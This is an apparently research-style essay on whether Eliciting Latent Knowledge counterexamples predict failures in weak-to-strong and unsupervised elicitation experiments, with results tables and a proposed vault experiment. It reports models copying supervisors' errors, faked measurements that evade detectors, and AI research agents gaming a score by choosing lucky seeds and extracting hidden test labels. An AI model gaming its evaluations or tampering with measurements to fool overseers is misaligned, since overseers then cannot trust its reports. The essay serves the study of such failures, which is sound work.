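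Burns anticipated part of this criticism in a 2022 essay. He accepted that a model may contain several truth-like features, but expected them to be few enough for researchers to list and sort through. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. They think adding consistency conditions will not solve the problem, since a representation of someone's beliefs will tend to satisfy those conditions too. This argument is plausible for simple logic, since most people don't believe both a statement and its negation. It is less convincing for the ELK penalty, which tests for a pattern that human inference produces.

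### Internal coherence maximization

The next major method looks for labels that support each other across a whole dataset. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call it internal coherence maximization (ICM), and describe unsupervised elicitation as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization that ignores the weak labels altogether. ICM gives a set of labels the score

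α × Σ*ᵢ* log *P*(label *i* | all the other labeled examples) − number of contradictions.

The first part measures mutual predictability, which is how confidently the pretrained model can predict each label from the others. The second counts violations of simple rules, such as the rule that two different answers to a math problem can't both be right. Without the second part, labeling everything "true" could score well, because each label would be easy to predict from the rest.

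One example uses four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, the reverse, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of that. Logic allows only one statement in each pair to be true. A model that has learned the concept of harmlessness can easily predict the choice of honesty from the choice of correct code, and vice versa, so the labels false, true, false, true get a high score.

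Trying every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Label a few examples at random, usually eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label the model finds most likely, given the existing labels.
3. Change labels where necessary to remove contradictions.
4. Keep the changes if the score rises. If it falls by an amount *d*, keep them with probability e^(−*d*/*T*), where the "temperature" *T* declines during the search.

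With the paper's settings, the search accepts a 5-point drop about 61% of the time at first and about 2% after a thousand steps, so it can escape a poor starting point and later settle. Starting with only wrong labels reduced accuracy moderately on TruthfulQA.

The table shows the percent accuracy of Llama 3 models given either ICM's labels or external labels. The GSM8K task is to mark candidate solutions to school mathematics problems as right or wrong. The Alpaca task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses, and the last task is to identify which of two blog posts a man wrote.

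| Task | ICM | Outside labels | Source of outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 | Correct answers |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 | Correct answers |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.5 | Individual human raters |
| Author's gender | 79.7 | 80.5 | Correct answers |

People identified the author's gender only about 60% of the time, so in that task ICM elicited an ability that human labelers lacked. Wen, Ankner and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with Anthropic's production human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

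*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* replies to Farquhar and colleagues that mutual predictability rules out many features that logical consistency allows. It does rule out arbitrary features. If the labels were assigned by coin toss, for example, no label would help predict another. But labels that record what people believe are both consistent and mutually predictable. In the SmartVault, a model that knows how viewers react to footage could confidently infer each viewer's verdict from the other verdicts. ICM narrows the candidates to coherent concepts that the model already has, and a human simulator would be one of them.

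Two results support this reading. In one test, the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model did not already associate the sun with quality. The method therefore finds a concept the model already associates with the task, whether or not it is the one users intended. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applied ICM to opinion surveys, where the correct label is an opinion. ICM's labels outperformed less coherent labels of equal accuracy on all of the paper's four datasets, and by about eight points on the two survey benchmarks, GlobalOpinionQA and OpinionQA. Coherence can thus help a model reproduce both people's opinions and true answers.

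*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account that clarifies the connection with ELK. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's answers, and shows that maximizing coherence amounts to finding the answers with the shortest description, given what the pretrained model has learned. It argues that a pretrained model provides the best guarantee available in practice, because it most closely approximates the process that generated the data. On this account, ICM resembles a complexity penalty that measures simplicity with the pretrained model. The penalty favors popular beliefs over the facts if those beliefs have shorter descriptions under a model trained on human writing.

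Later tests also raised doubts about how much ICM's full procedure contributes. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* that fine-tuning a model on its own answers, after removing contradictions, came close to fine-tuning on correct labels for Alpaca and GSM8K, but not for TruthfulQA. Repeatedly using a model's predictions as examples in its next prompt also worked well. Unlike the bootstrapping in weak-to-strong training, this procedure keeps the model the same size throughout.

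Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, its label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labeled 256 examples. On the gender task, accuracy rose to about 65%, then fell to about 60%. The original researchers confirmed the settings, and other groups reported similar problems. Shrivastava's group also found that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA can leak information. The rule requires two responses to share a label whenever their correct labels are the same, so one obviously false response can reveal that several others are false.

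### When something else is more salient than truth

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets meant to be harder in ways that real oversight would be. They tested CCS, PCA and repeated prompting. They used repeated prompting in place of ICM because it gives labels of similar accuracy with much less compute. They also tested probes trained on easy questions with known answers, which are closer to the basic ELK strategy.

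In the first challenge, Llama 3.1 8B received pairs of right and wrong solutions to GSM8K problems, with a distracting feature added to a randomly chosen solution in each pair.

| Added feature | Typical change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor's agreement with the solution | A fall of more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra punctuation | Within 5 points |
| Past or future tense | Within 2 points |

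All three features were equally uninformative about which solution was right. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did the most damage because an authority's view is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. They did not measure salience separately, so this explanation is untested.

Two other datasets also had competing features. LIAR contains political statements, each with a label for accuracy and an unrelated label for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, almost every method's answers matched its political leaning better than its accuracy. In a set of online comments, most methods tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about explicitness. The same methods did well when the prompts asked for political leaning or toxicity, which suggests that they mostly found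 the more prominent feature regardless of the prompt.

The second challenge was rare cases. An overseer of the SmartVault may have many recordings of ordinary nights and none of a confirmed theft. To imitate this, the researchers trained methods on sequences of computer commands, 99% or 100% of which were safe, and tested whether the methods ranked malicious sequences below safe ones. Only the probe trained on easy questions exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B model. The imbalance did not affect this probe because its training data came from elsewhere.

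The third was questions without a correct answer. The researchers mixed mathematics problems with political value judgments, and hoped that methods would give the political judgments middling scores. They measured the share of the total variation in scores that came from the mathematics; 50% would mean that a method scored both kinds alike. Every method without full supervision stayed below 60%. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the work, adds that repeated prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. Those labels are highly coherent, since a reader could predict each from the others, even though none of them is a fact.

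An ensemble of PCA probes was the only method that tracked accuracy more than political leaning on LIAR, but it failed on the comments. Christiano and colleagues suggest instead that developers train varied reporters and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. The 2026 ensembles add up the scores of 128 or 256 probes, so the other probes could outweigh a single probe that detects a theft.

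*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines a related problem in probes that detect false statements. Many of them missed falsehoods that a model produced while playing a character who denies the facts. To find out why, the researchers built three datasets. True statements tend to be less likely than false ones in one dataset, disbelieved by the character in another, and contrary to an instruction in the third. In ordinary data, true statements often have the opposite properties, so a probe can learn one of those properties instead of truth and still appear to detect lies. Reversing the relationship shows whether the probe has learned truth or the other property, and is a stronger test than making that property random.

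### How closely the failures follow the counterexample

The methods failed in a simpler way than the ELK counterexample describes. Christiano and colleagues imagine a reporter that infers what the checks test and adjusts its answers to pass. In the experiments, answers that tracked a professor's opinion or a political leaning passed without any adjustment, because the checks never compared cases in which such answers should behave differently from true ones. The results support the claim that wrong answers can be consistent, but they don't show whether a reporter could fake consistency with little computation under checks designed to expose it.

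The experiment with Alice's stated opinion gives the cleanest evidence for the first claim. The correct answer could still be read from the activations, but the probe followed Alice, and the failure went away when the researchers removed the added text. However, her opinion was random and printed in the prompt. A viewer's opinion about the diamond would usually be correct and wouldn't appear in the input, so the model would have to compute it. The experiment with company texts has no printed opinion, and in it only CCS's answers failed, for about half of its random starts.

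None of these studies tried the original proposal of comparing scenes with different visible evidence. One obstacle is deciding which scenes should get the same answer. Two almost identical recordings may hide a real difference, such as a theft that succeeded on one night and failed on the other, and a crude penalty would then punish an honest reporter for giving different answers. The check for strange correlations avoids this by using averages over many scenes, but it needs a predictor that can generate those scenes and a reporter that can answer several questions about each. Canavan and colleagues list more sophisticated consistency properties among the ideas they did not study.

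Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. If one neuron in the predictor represents the diamond being in the room at ten minutes and feeds strongly into another that represents it being there at eleven minutes, that connection explains why the two answers agree, whereas a human simulator's answers agree because it searches for a story that fits the footage. A penalty could favor the first kind of explanation, but they have no definition of an explanation precise enough to use in an algorithm. They also see promise in combining consistency checks with penalties on computation time, but they think there is a less than 50% chance that this would force even a bad reporter to use direct translation internally.

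To test the missing part of the counterexample in a small experiment, researchers could write many pairs of simulated burglaries with the same outcome, where the camera catches only one of each pair, and train reporters with a penalty for disagreement within a pair. They would then test the reporters on single burglaries that hide the theft in new ways. If the penalty works, the reporters should detect those thefts too. The counterexample predicts that a reporter with enough capacity will instead learn which kinds of scenes appear in the paired checks, give matching answers there, and report what the camera shows everywhere else.

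## Whether the counterexamples predict the observed failures

Most counterexamples to ELK strategies describe a model that can easily predict what its overseers would say. Students in ordinary weak-to-strong experiments are poor at imitating their supervisors, so their successes are only weak evidence against the counterexamples. Experiments in which researchers deliberately made imitation easy are a better test.

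### Controlling the supervisor's mistakes

Burns and colleagues ran several such experiments. In the experiment on science questions, the supervisors were linear classifiers that used only the first 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 features of a mid-sized model's internal representations. They answered between 57.6% and 84.5% of the questions correctly and labeled about 13,000 further questions for the students. The students barely improved on these supervisors, although they easily overcame random errors.

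Even so, the students did not copy perfectly. Burns and colleagues think the cause was limited data and a light penalty on squared weights. That penalty resembles ELK's complexity penalty, but it did not lead the students to the truth. The researchers left it at its default strength, so a stronger one might still help.

Experiments on three language tasks kept the error rate fixed and changed which labels were wrong. In four versions, the errors fell on the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, the questions where the strong ceiling model was least confident, or those where it was most confident and correct. The performance gap recovered (PGR) varied greatly between versions. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training, but when the errors fell on the longest prompts, students quickly learned to answer those prompts wrongly.

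A student can repeat its supervisor's mistakes by learning any simple rule that predicts them, such as that long prompts get wrong labels. This requires neither a model of human reasoning nor the elaborate inference that Christiano and colleagues attribute to the human simulator.

Burns and colleagues made imitation easiest by writing the supervisor's verdict into every prompt. The table compares average PGR with and without the verdict.

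| Training method | Original prompts | Verdict in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | About 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Auxiliary confidence loss | About 0.8 | 0.046 |

The confidence loss recovered little of the gap on average, but its results varied widely, and on several tasks it recovered a noticeable part. Students probably learned to repeat the verdict before the loss could preserve their own answers.

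These results come close to confirming the human simulator counterexample for naive fine-tuning. The students could answer many of the questions correctly but stopped doing so when imitation became easy. A further control with a random verdict in the prompt would show how much of the drop came from the added sentence itself.

### Tampering with measurements

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built a version of the SmartVault from short Python programs. The vault is a list that initially contains a diamond. A protector and a robber then act on the list, and three measurements check the shine, hardness and printed description of its contents. In one example, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, while altered code fakes the other two measurements.

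The overseers have a trusted set of simple programs, whose measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted set, whose measurements are sometimes wrong. In a tenth of the untrusted training examples, all three measurements wrongly indicate that a diamond is still there. The researchers fine-tuned a language model to predict the measurements, then looked for ways to make it rank real successes above faked ones without correct labels for the untrusted set.

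This recreates the tie between the two reporters, because a reporter that tracks the diamond and one that predicts the measurements give the same answers on the trusted set. On the untrusted set, a perfect predictor of the measurements would give real and faked successes the same score, so its AUROC for telling them apart would be 0.5.

Roger and colleagues built three other datasets with the same structure. The table shows how well the fine-tuned models predicted whether all the measurements would be positive, and how well the detection methods worked.

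| Dataset | AUROC for predicting the measurements | Detection of faked successes |
|---|---|---|
| Vault programs | 0.93 | Four methods clearly beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | 0.91 | The best method was useful but far from reliable |
| Texts edited according to a list of conditions | 0.75 | The best method beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling |
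| Programs with test cases | 0.80 | No method beat the baselines |

The paper is inconsistent about how well the four methods perform on the vault programs. Its summary puts them close to a probe trained on correct labels, but another passage puts them well below it.

The most surprising result came from the stories, where probes trained only on the trusted examples, which is nearly the basic ELK strategy, ranked faked successes above real ones, with an AUROC well below 0.5. Probes that predicted the measurements would not do this. The strategy failed in a situation like the one in the counterexample, but the probes seem to have followed some other feature.

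On the stories, the best method used failed attempts at tampering. When measurements disagree, something has probably interfered with at least one of them. The researchers trained a probe to recognize such cases, hoping it would also recognize tampering that corrupted every measurement. This is reasonable if the model represents failed and successful tampering similarly, but it doesn't help against a plan that has never visibly failed, which is the kind Christiano and colleagues worry about.

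The poor results on programs with test cases are harder to interpret, because the models were not very good at predicting the measurements and may have had no latent knowledge of whether a program worked. The datasets were also fixed, so the experiment did not search for tampering that would evade the detector. In the SmartVault, the search for good-looking footage makes undetected tampering likely.

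### Supervisors with consistent biases

*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) tested whether strong models behave worse on topics their weak supervisors know little about. It trained students to be harmless, in some cases with a second goal that conflicted with harmlessness. Students often became more harmless overall than their supervisors, but they misbehaved more often on topics the supervisor did not know, and this problem grew with the capability gap. A similar pattern appeared without a conflicting goal.

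The paper calls this deception, but the student could also do badly on topics outside the supervisor's knowledge simply because the supervisor's labels are least informative there. The finding fits the ELK prediction that answers get worse where nobody can check them, but it does not show that the student had learned what its supervisor would miss.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tested a bias that a model could exploit. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. When the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for pointing out the mistake and *s* for agreeing, where *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5 during training.

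If every value of *s* was equally likely, its average was 1, so agreeing with a wrong answer earned the same average reward as correcting it. This is another tie, and ordinary training did not make the model favor the truth. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers the model accepted, was 47.4% before training and 47.9% afterward, so the bias existed before training and training did not remove it.

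Harris and colleagues then included the value of *s* in each training prompt as a description of how easily the evaluator was swayed. In the final test, they told the model that the evaluator could not be swayed. The average false-positive rate fell to 21.6%, though three of the nine training runs kept the original bias. The rate did not fall when they assigned the descriptions at random.

Political bias showed a similar effect. Training a model on articles written from partisan viewpoints reduced its rate of even-handed answers from 82.0% to 49.8%. Labeling each article with its viewpoint and then asking for an unbiased answer raised the rate to 64.8%. In both experiments, the method depends on the overseers knowing how their feedback is biased, but people watching the SmartVault could not describe a kind of tampering they had never thought of.

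Human labels have also failed because they contained too little information about the right answer. Wen and colleagues found that labels from five people did not bring out the model's ability to identify an author's gender. The labels were perfectly consistent but only 53.8% accurate on the training examples, so they could fail even if the model never learned to simulate a human.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches the same theoretical conclusion as Somerstep and colleagues, that more data may not fix consistent biases. These biases can persist even if the student does not simulate anyone.

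### What the automated search found

The largest gains in recent weak-to-strong research come from methods that AI agents devised. Wen and colleagues ran nine agents for a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000. Anthropic gave each agent a slightly different and deliberately vague starting point, because agents without separate directions soon converged on a few ideas such as self-training.

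The table lists five of the agents' methods and the PGR of each on human preferences between chat responses. The links to ELK are inferred from how the methods work.

| Method | PGR | What it treats as a sign of a good label or answer | Nearest ELK strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search with an evolution strategy | 0.93 | The preference stays the same when the two responses swap places | Consistency constraint |
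| Estimated label reliability | 0.78 | The student's own view, weighed against the supervisor's likely error rate | Handling label errors |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | The label fits patterns in the student's representations | Discarding outliers |
| Two-stage curriculum | 0.68 | The supervisor is confident | Complexity penalty |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | The student's loss on the example falls a lot during training | Complexity penalty |

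The method with the highest score of the five first uses contrast-consistent search to find a direction in the student's activations. It then gives more weight to weak labels that agree with this direction. Finally, it makes small random changes to the student's weights and favors those that make its answers confident and independent of order. If *p* is the probability that the first response is better and *q* is the same probability after the responses swap places, the score for each pair is

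(1 − |*p* − (1 − *q*)|) × |2*p* − 1|.

If the student gives the first response a 0.9 probability of being better, and gives whichever response is first after the order is swapped a probability of 0.1, it prefers the same response both times and scores 0.8. If both probabilities are 0.9, it prefers whichever response comes first and scores 0.16. Training for a high score removes a real fault in language models, which is that their preferences can depend on the order of the responses, but a human simulator would also prefer the same response in either order.

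The reliability method estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of examples, then combines the supervisor's label with the student's prediction. Suppose the student gives 80% to one answer and the supervisor, whose labels are 80% reliable, chooses the same answer. If their errors are independent, the probability that the answer is right is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. If the same footage has misled both, the method becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

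Overlap density has a more direct weakness, because it keeps the half of the data whose labels are easiest to predict from the student's representations, especially where similar examples have the same label. This removes random errors but would keep predictable ones. In Burns and colleagues' experiment with science questions, it would probably keep many of the mistakes the students were already copying. The counterexample therefore predicts that overlap density will work well when errors are random and badly when they are systematic, but Wen and colleagues did not make that comparison.

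The failures to transfer have a different explanation, and neither shows that a student simulated its supervisor. The runner-up method that made coding performance worse relied on the student's answers before fine-tuning, which were much weaker in coding than in mathematics. On Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers tried the reliability method, but the base model's preferences between responses were too weak to correct many labels. They had only asked it to choose between "A" and "B", and suspect a better way of asking would have helped.

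The agents' behavior resembles the SmartVault more closely than most of the student experiments do. The agents searched for ways to raise a score, and some of those ways did not involve better weak-to-strong training. They submitted many models to pick lucky random seeds. They also worked out hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether PGR rose. On coding problems, they ran the programs. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, but they could recognize them from the agents' code and records.

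### Scoring the pairs

The table compares each prediction with the evidence. "Confirmed" means the counterexample's condition was present and the technique failed for the predicted reason. "Untested" means the condition was absent or nobody measured it, whether or not the technique worked.

| Technique | Prediction | Was the condition present? | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | The student repeats mistakes it can predict | Yes, by design | Little gain on science questions, almost none with the verdict in the prompt | Confirmed |
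| Training on easy cases with correct labels | The reporter follows the measurements | Yes, by design | Worse than chance on the stories | Failed, probably for another reason |
| Confidence loss | The student keeps the supervisor's answer if it learns that answer early | Probably, with the verdict in the prompt | PGR of 0.046 | Supported |
| Consistency between a statement and its negation | The probe follows a consistent opinion | Yes, by design | Many probes followed Alice | Confirmed |
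| Consistency between scenes | The reporter learns what the checks test | No experiment | None | Untested |
| Weight decay, dropout, LoRA | The student imitates because imitation is simpler | Not measured | No clear gain | Untested |
| Early stopping | The student learns to imitate before it learns the truth | No | Accuracy rose before it fell | Untested |
| Reading middle layers | The probe follows a misleading signal that appears before the truth | No | Mostly correct answers | Untested |
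| Bootstrapping | The last student inherits the first supervisor's mistakes | Not measured | Gains in chess, slight losses in later chains | Untested |
| Debate | Labels stay wrong where people cannot understand the facts | No | Mixed gains | Untested |
| Generative fine-tuning | Text that reflects the supervisor's mistakes makes the student repeat them | Probably not | Higher PGR | Untested |

Penalties on running time and on working with many predictors have no weak-to-strong experiments to score.

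In the cases that support a counterexample, the researchers deliberately made the supervisor easy to imitate or added a competing opinion. Without these changes, students still repeat some of their supervisors' mistakes and lose accuracy late in training, but this is only a mild form of the same failure.

Many of the larger failures have other causes, most clearly in reward modeling. Even stopping training at the best point would have raised PGR there by only about five points, so imitation late in training explains little of the missing performance, though students may have learned some mistakes earlier. The gain from generative fine-tuning suggests that the students also had trouble finding the right concept.

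Unbalanced data caused other failures, both for the confidence loss and for unsupervised methods, but it isn't always harmful. Canavan and colleagues trained probes only on incorrect mathematics solutions and found that two methods did at least as well as with balanced data. Training only on correct solutions made both methods much worse, a difference that no ELK counterexample predicts.

In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) analyze a related problem. A model that learns to recognize cows mostly from pictures of pastures may rely on the grass. Suppose atypical pictures, such as cows in a desert, make up a share *a* of the supervisor's training data and *b* of the student's. In their analysis, if *a* = *b*, the student always surpasses the supervisor given enough weak labels. As (*a* − *b*)² grows, the gain tends to shrink, and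 it can disappear even with unlimited labels. In their experiments, retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident improved results.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments with images and text that changes in the data can also leave students worse than their supervisors. Imitation alone would not explain this. The paper's proposed remedy learns how much weight to give each of several weak supervisors, and it gave more to the accurate ones.

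Some methods may fail because ordinary training leaves little to elicit. EleutherAI used probes to remove the 10% of weak labels that fit the strong model's activations worst. It also tried replacing the weak labels with the probes' predictions. Both methods did worse than ordinary training on most datasets. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already elicit nearly everything a model of this size knows about these tasks.

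Successes can have other causes too. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* examines how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a supervisor with 70% accuracy. Its experiments with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks suggest the gain depends partly on the student and supervisor knowing different things. If a student improves by learning new things from its supervisor, that improvement is not evidence against a counterexample about eliciting what the student already knew.

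### How useful the counterexamples are

The case for using counterexamples to guide experiments is that they identify conditions that standard benchmarks leave out. Christiano and colleagues described the danger of easy imitation in 2021. In 2023, Burns and colleagues created that condition, and students that had seemed to generalize well stopped doing so. PGR on the original tasks did not predict how large the drop would be.

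Waiting for failures to appear in practice is also risky. Canavan and colleagues point out that a method for finding violations that people cannot detect might fail silently until the consequences are catastrophic. Researchers can at least use a counterexample to decide what to check before that happens.

Christiano and colleagues also defend their use of unrealistically simple predictors. They would find it strange if a strategy worked for the messy reasoning of a real AI but failed for a Bayes net, and they expect real models to use something like Bayes net inference for some of their reasoning. When they tried other simple kinds of predictor, they found that similar counterexamples applied.

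Critics can reply that the most serious counterexamples describe conditions that no current testbed creates. No experiment has a predictor whose concepts are so foreign that translating them takes more computation than simulating a person. None has searched for tampering that could fool a reporter trained with ELK's penalties. Until someone creates these conditions, a counterexample can be logically correct without indicating which methods will fail in the next few years.

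Developers may also be able to avoid some of the conditions. Burns and colleagues propose aligning a moderately superhuman model and then using it to help align stronger ones. They suggest that the first step might only need to bridge, for example, four orders of magnitude of effective compute. In that case, a counterexample that applies only to much larger predictors would not rule out the first step. But the plan assumes that the concepts people care about will be natural to the superhuman model, and in the ontology counterexample they might not be.

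So far, the counterexamples have been useful for choosing which conditions to create, but they have not predicted well what goes wrong in ordinary experiments. This is roughly what we should expect from their design, because a counterexample only has to be possible. Burns and colleagues recommend using theory in a similar way, by listing the assumptions behind a result and testing how much the result changes when those assumptions fail.

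### An experiment on translation and simulation

Most of the untested predictions depend on how hard translation is compared with simulation. An experiment could vary both in an artificial vault.

1. Researchers generate written logs of events in the vault. Each log contains a code that determines whether the diamond is safe, and a description of what the camera shows. There are *T* different codes and *S* different scenes.
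2. They train a predictor to continue the logs. Later events depend on both the code and the scene, so the predictor has to keep track of both.
3. They freeze the predictor and train a separate reporter to say whether the diamond is safe, with a penalty on the reporter's complexity. In these examples, the code and the scene always point to the same answer.
4. They test the reporter on hidden thefts, in which the code means "stolen" but the scene looks normal. Every code and every scene in the test has also appeared in training.

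A direct translator has to store what each code means, while a human simulator has to store how a viewer would react to each scene. At one bit per item, their complexities are about *T* and *S* bits respectively. The researchers could set *T* and *S* each to 16, 128 and 1,024 and try all nine combinations. They should repeat each combination about ten times, because Harris and colleagues' results show how much training runs can differ.

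The predictor might represent all the codes for "safe" with one internal feature, as the natural abstractions hypothesis suggests. Translation would then be easy however many codes there were. The researchers should therefore measure both difficulties after training the predictor. Using logs in which the correct answers differ from the viewer's, they could train one reporter on each set of answers and count how many examples each reporter needs to reach 95% accuracy. This would also show whether the predictor has the information that both reporters need.

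| Answers about hidden thefts | What the result would mean |
|---|---|
| Correct while translation is easier, then the viewer's once simulation is easier | The counterexample to the complexity penalty names the right cause |
| Correct even when simulation is much easier | The prediction is wrong for this kind of predictor, and something else favors the truth |
| The viewer's even when translation is much easier | The reporter fails as predicted but for another reason, perhaps because scenes are more prominent in the predictor |
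| Neither | The reporter has not learned the task, so the result does not count for or against the counterexample |

In a second version, with weak labels, the researchers would make hidden thefts 20% of the training examples and label them "safe", as a viewer would. By the earlier calculation, with both reporters 95% confident, the truthful reporter loses about 0.85 bits per example. The penalty would favor it only if *S* exceeded *T* by more than 0.85 times the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, that would take over 8,500 scenes, or fewer than two examples per scene. The viewer's mistakes would then be almost as hard to learn as random flips. A complexity penalty should therefore rarely be enough when weak labels contain frequent, predictable errors.

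A control group would get random errors at the same rate. Li and Cai show for linear students that matching the error rates is not enough, so the researchers would also need to check directly that the reporter can learn the viewer's mistakes. Since the theory does not cover nonlinear fine-tuning, the experiment would test whether the same principle holds there.

With small changes, researchers could also use this setup for the tests suggested earlier for generative fine-tuning and the confidence loss.

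Even a clear switch at the expected point would not show that real AI systems will ever reach that point. To find out, researchers could measure the difficulty of translation and simulation in the same way in language models of increasing size, using questions where the truth and a common human mistake are both known. The large-predictor counterexample would become a more practical concern if translation became steadily harder relative to simulation. A flat or falling ratio would give less reason to expect that failure in somewhat larger models.
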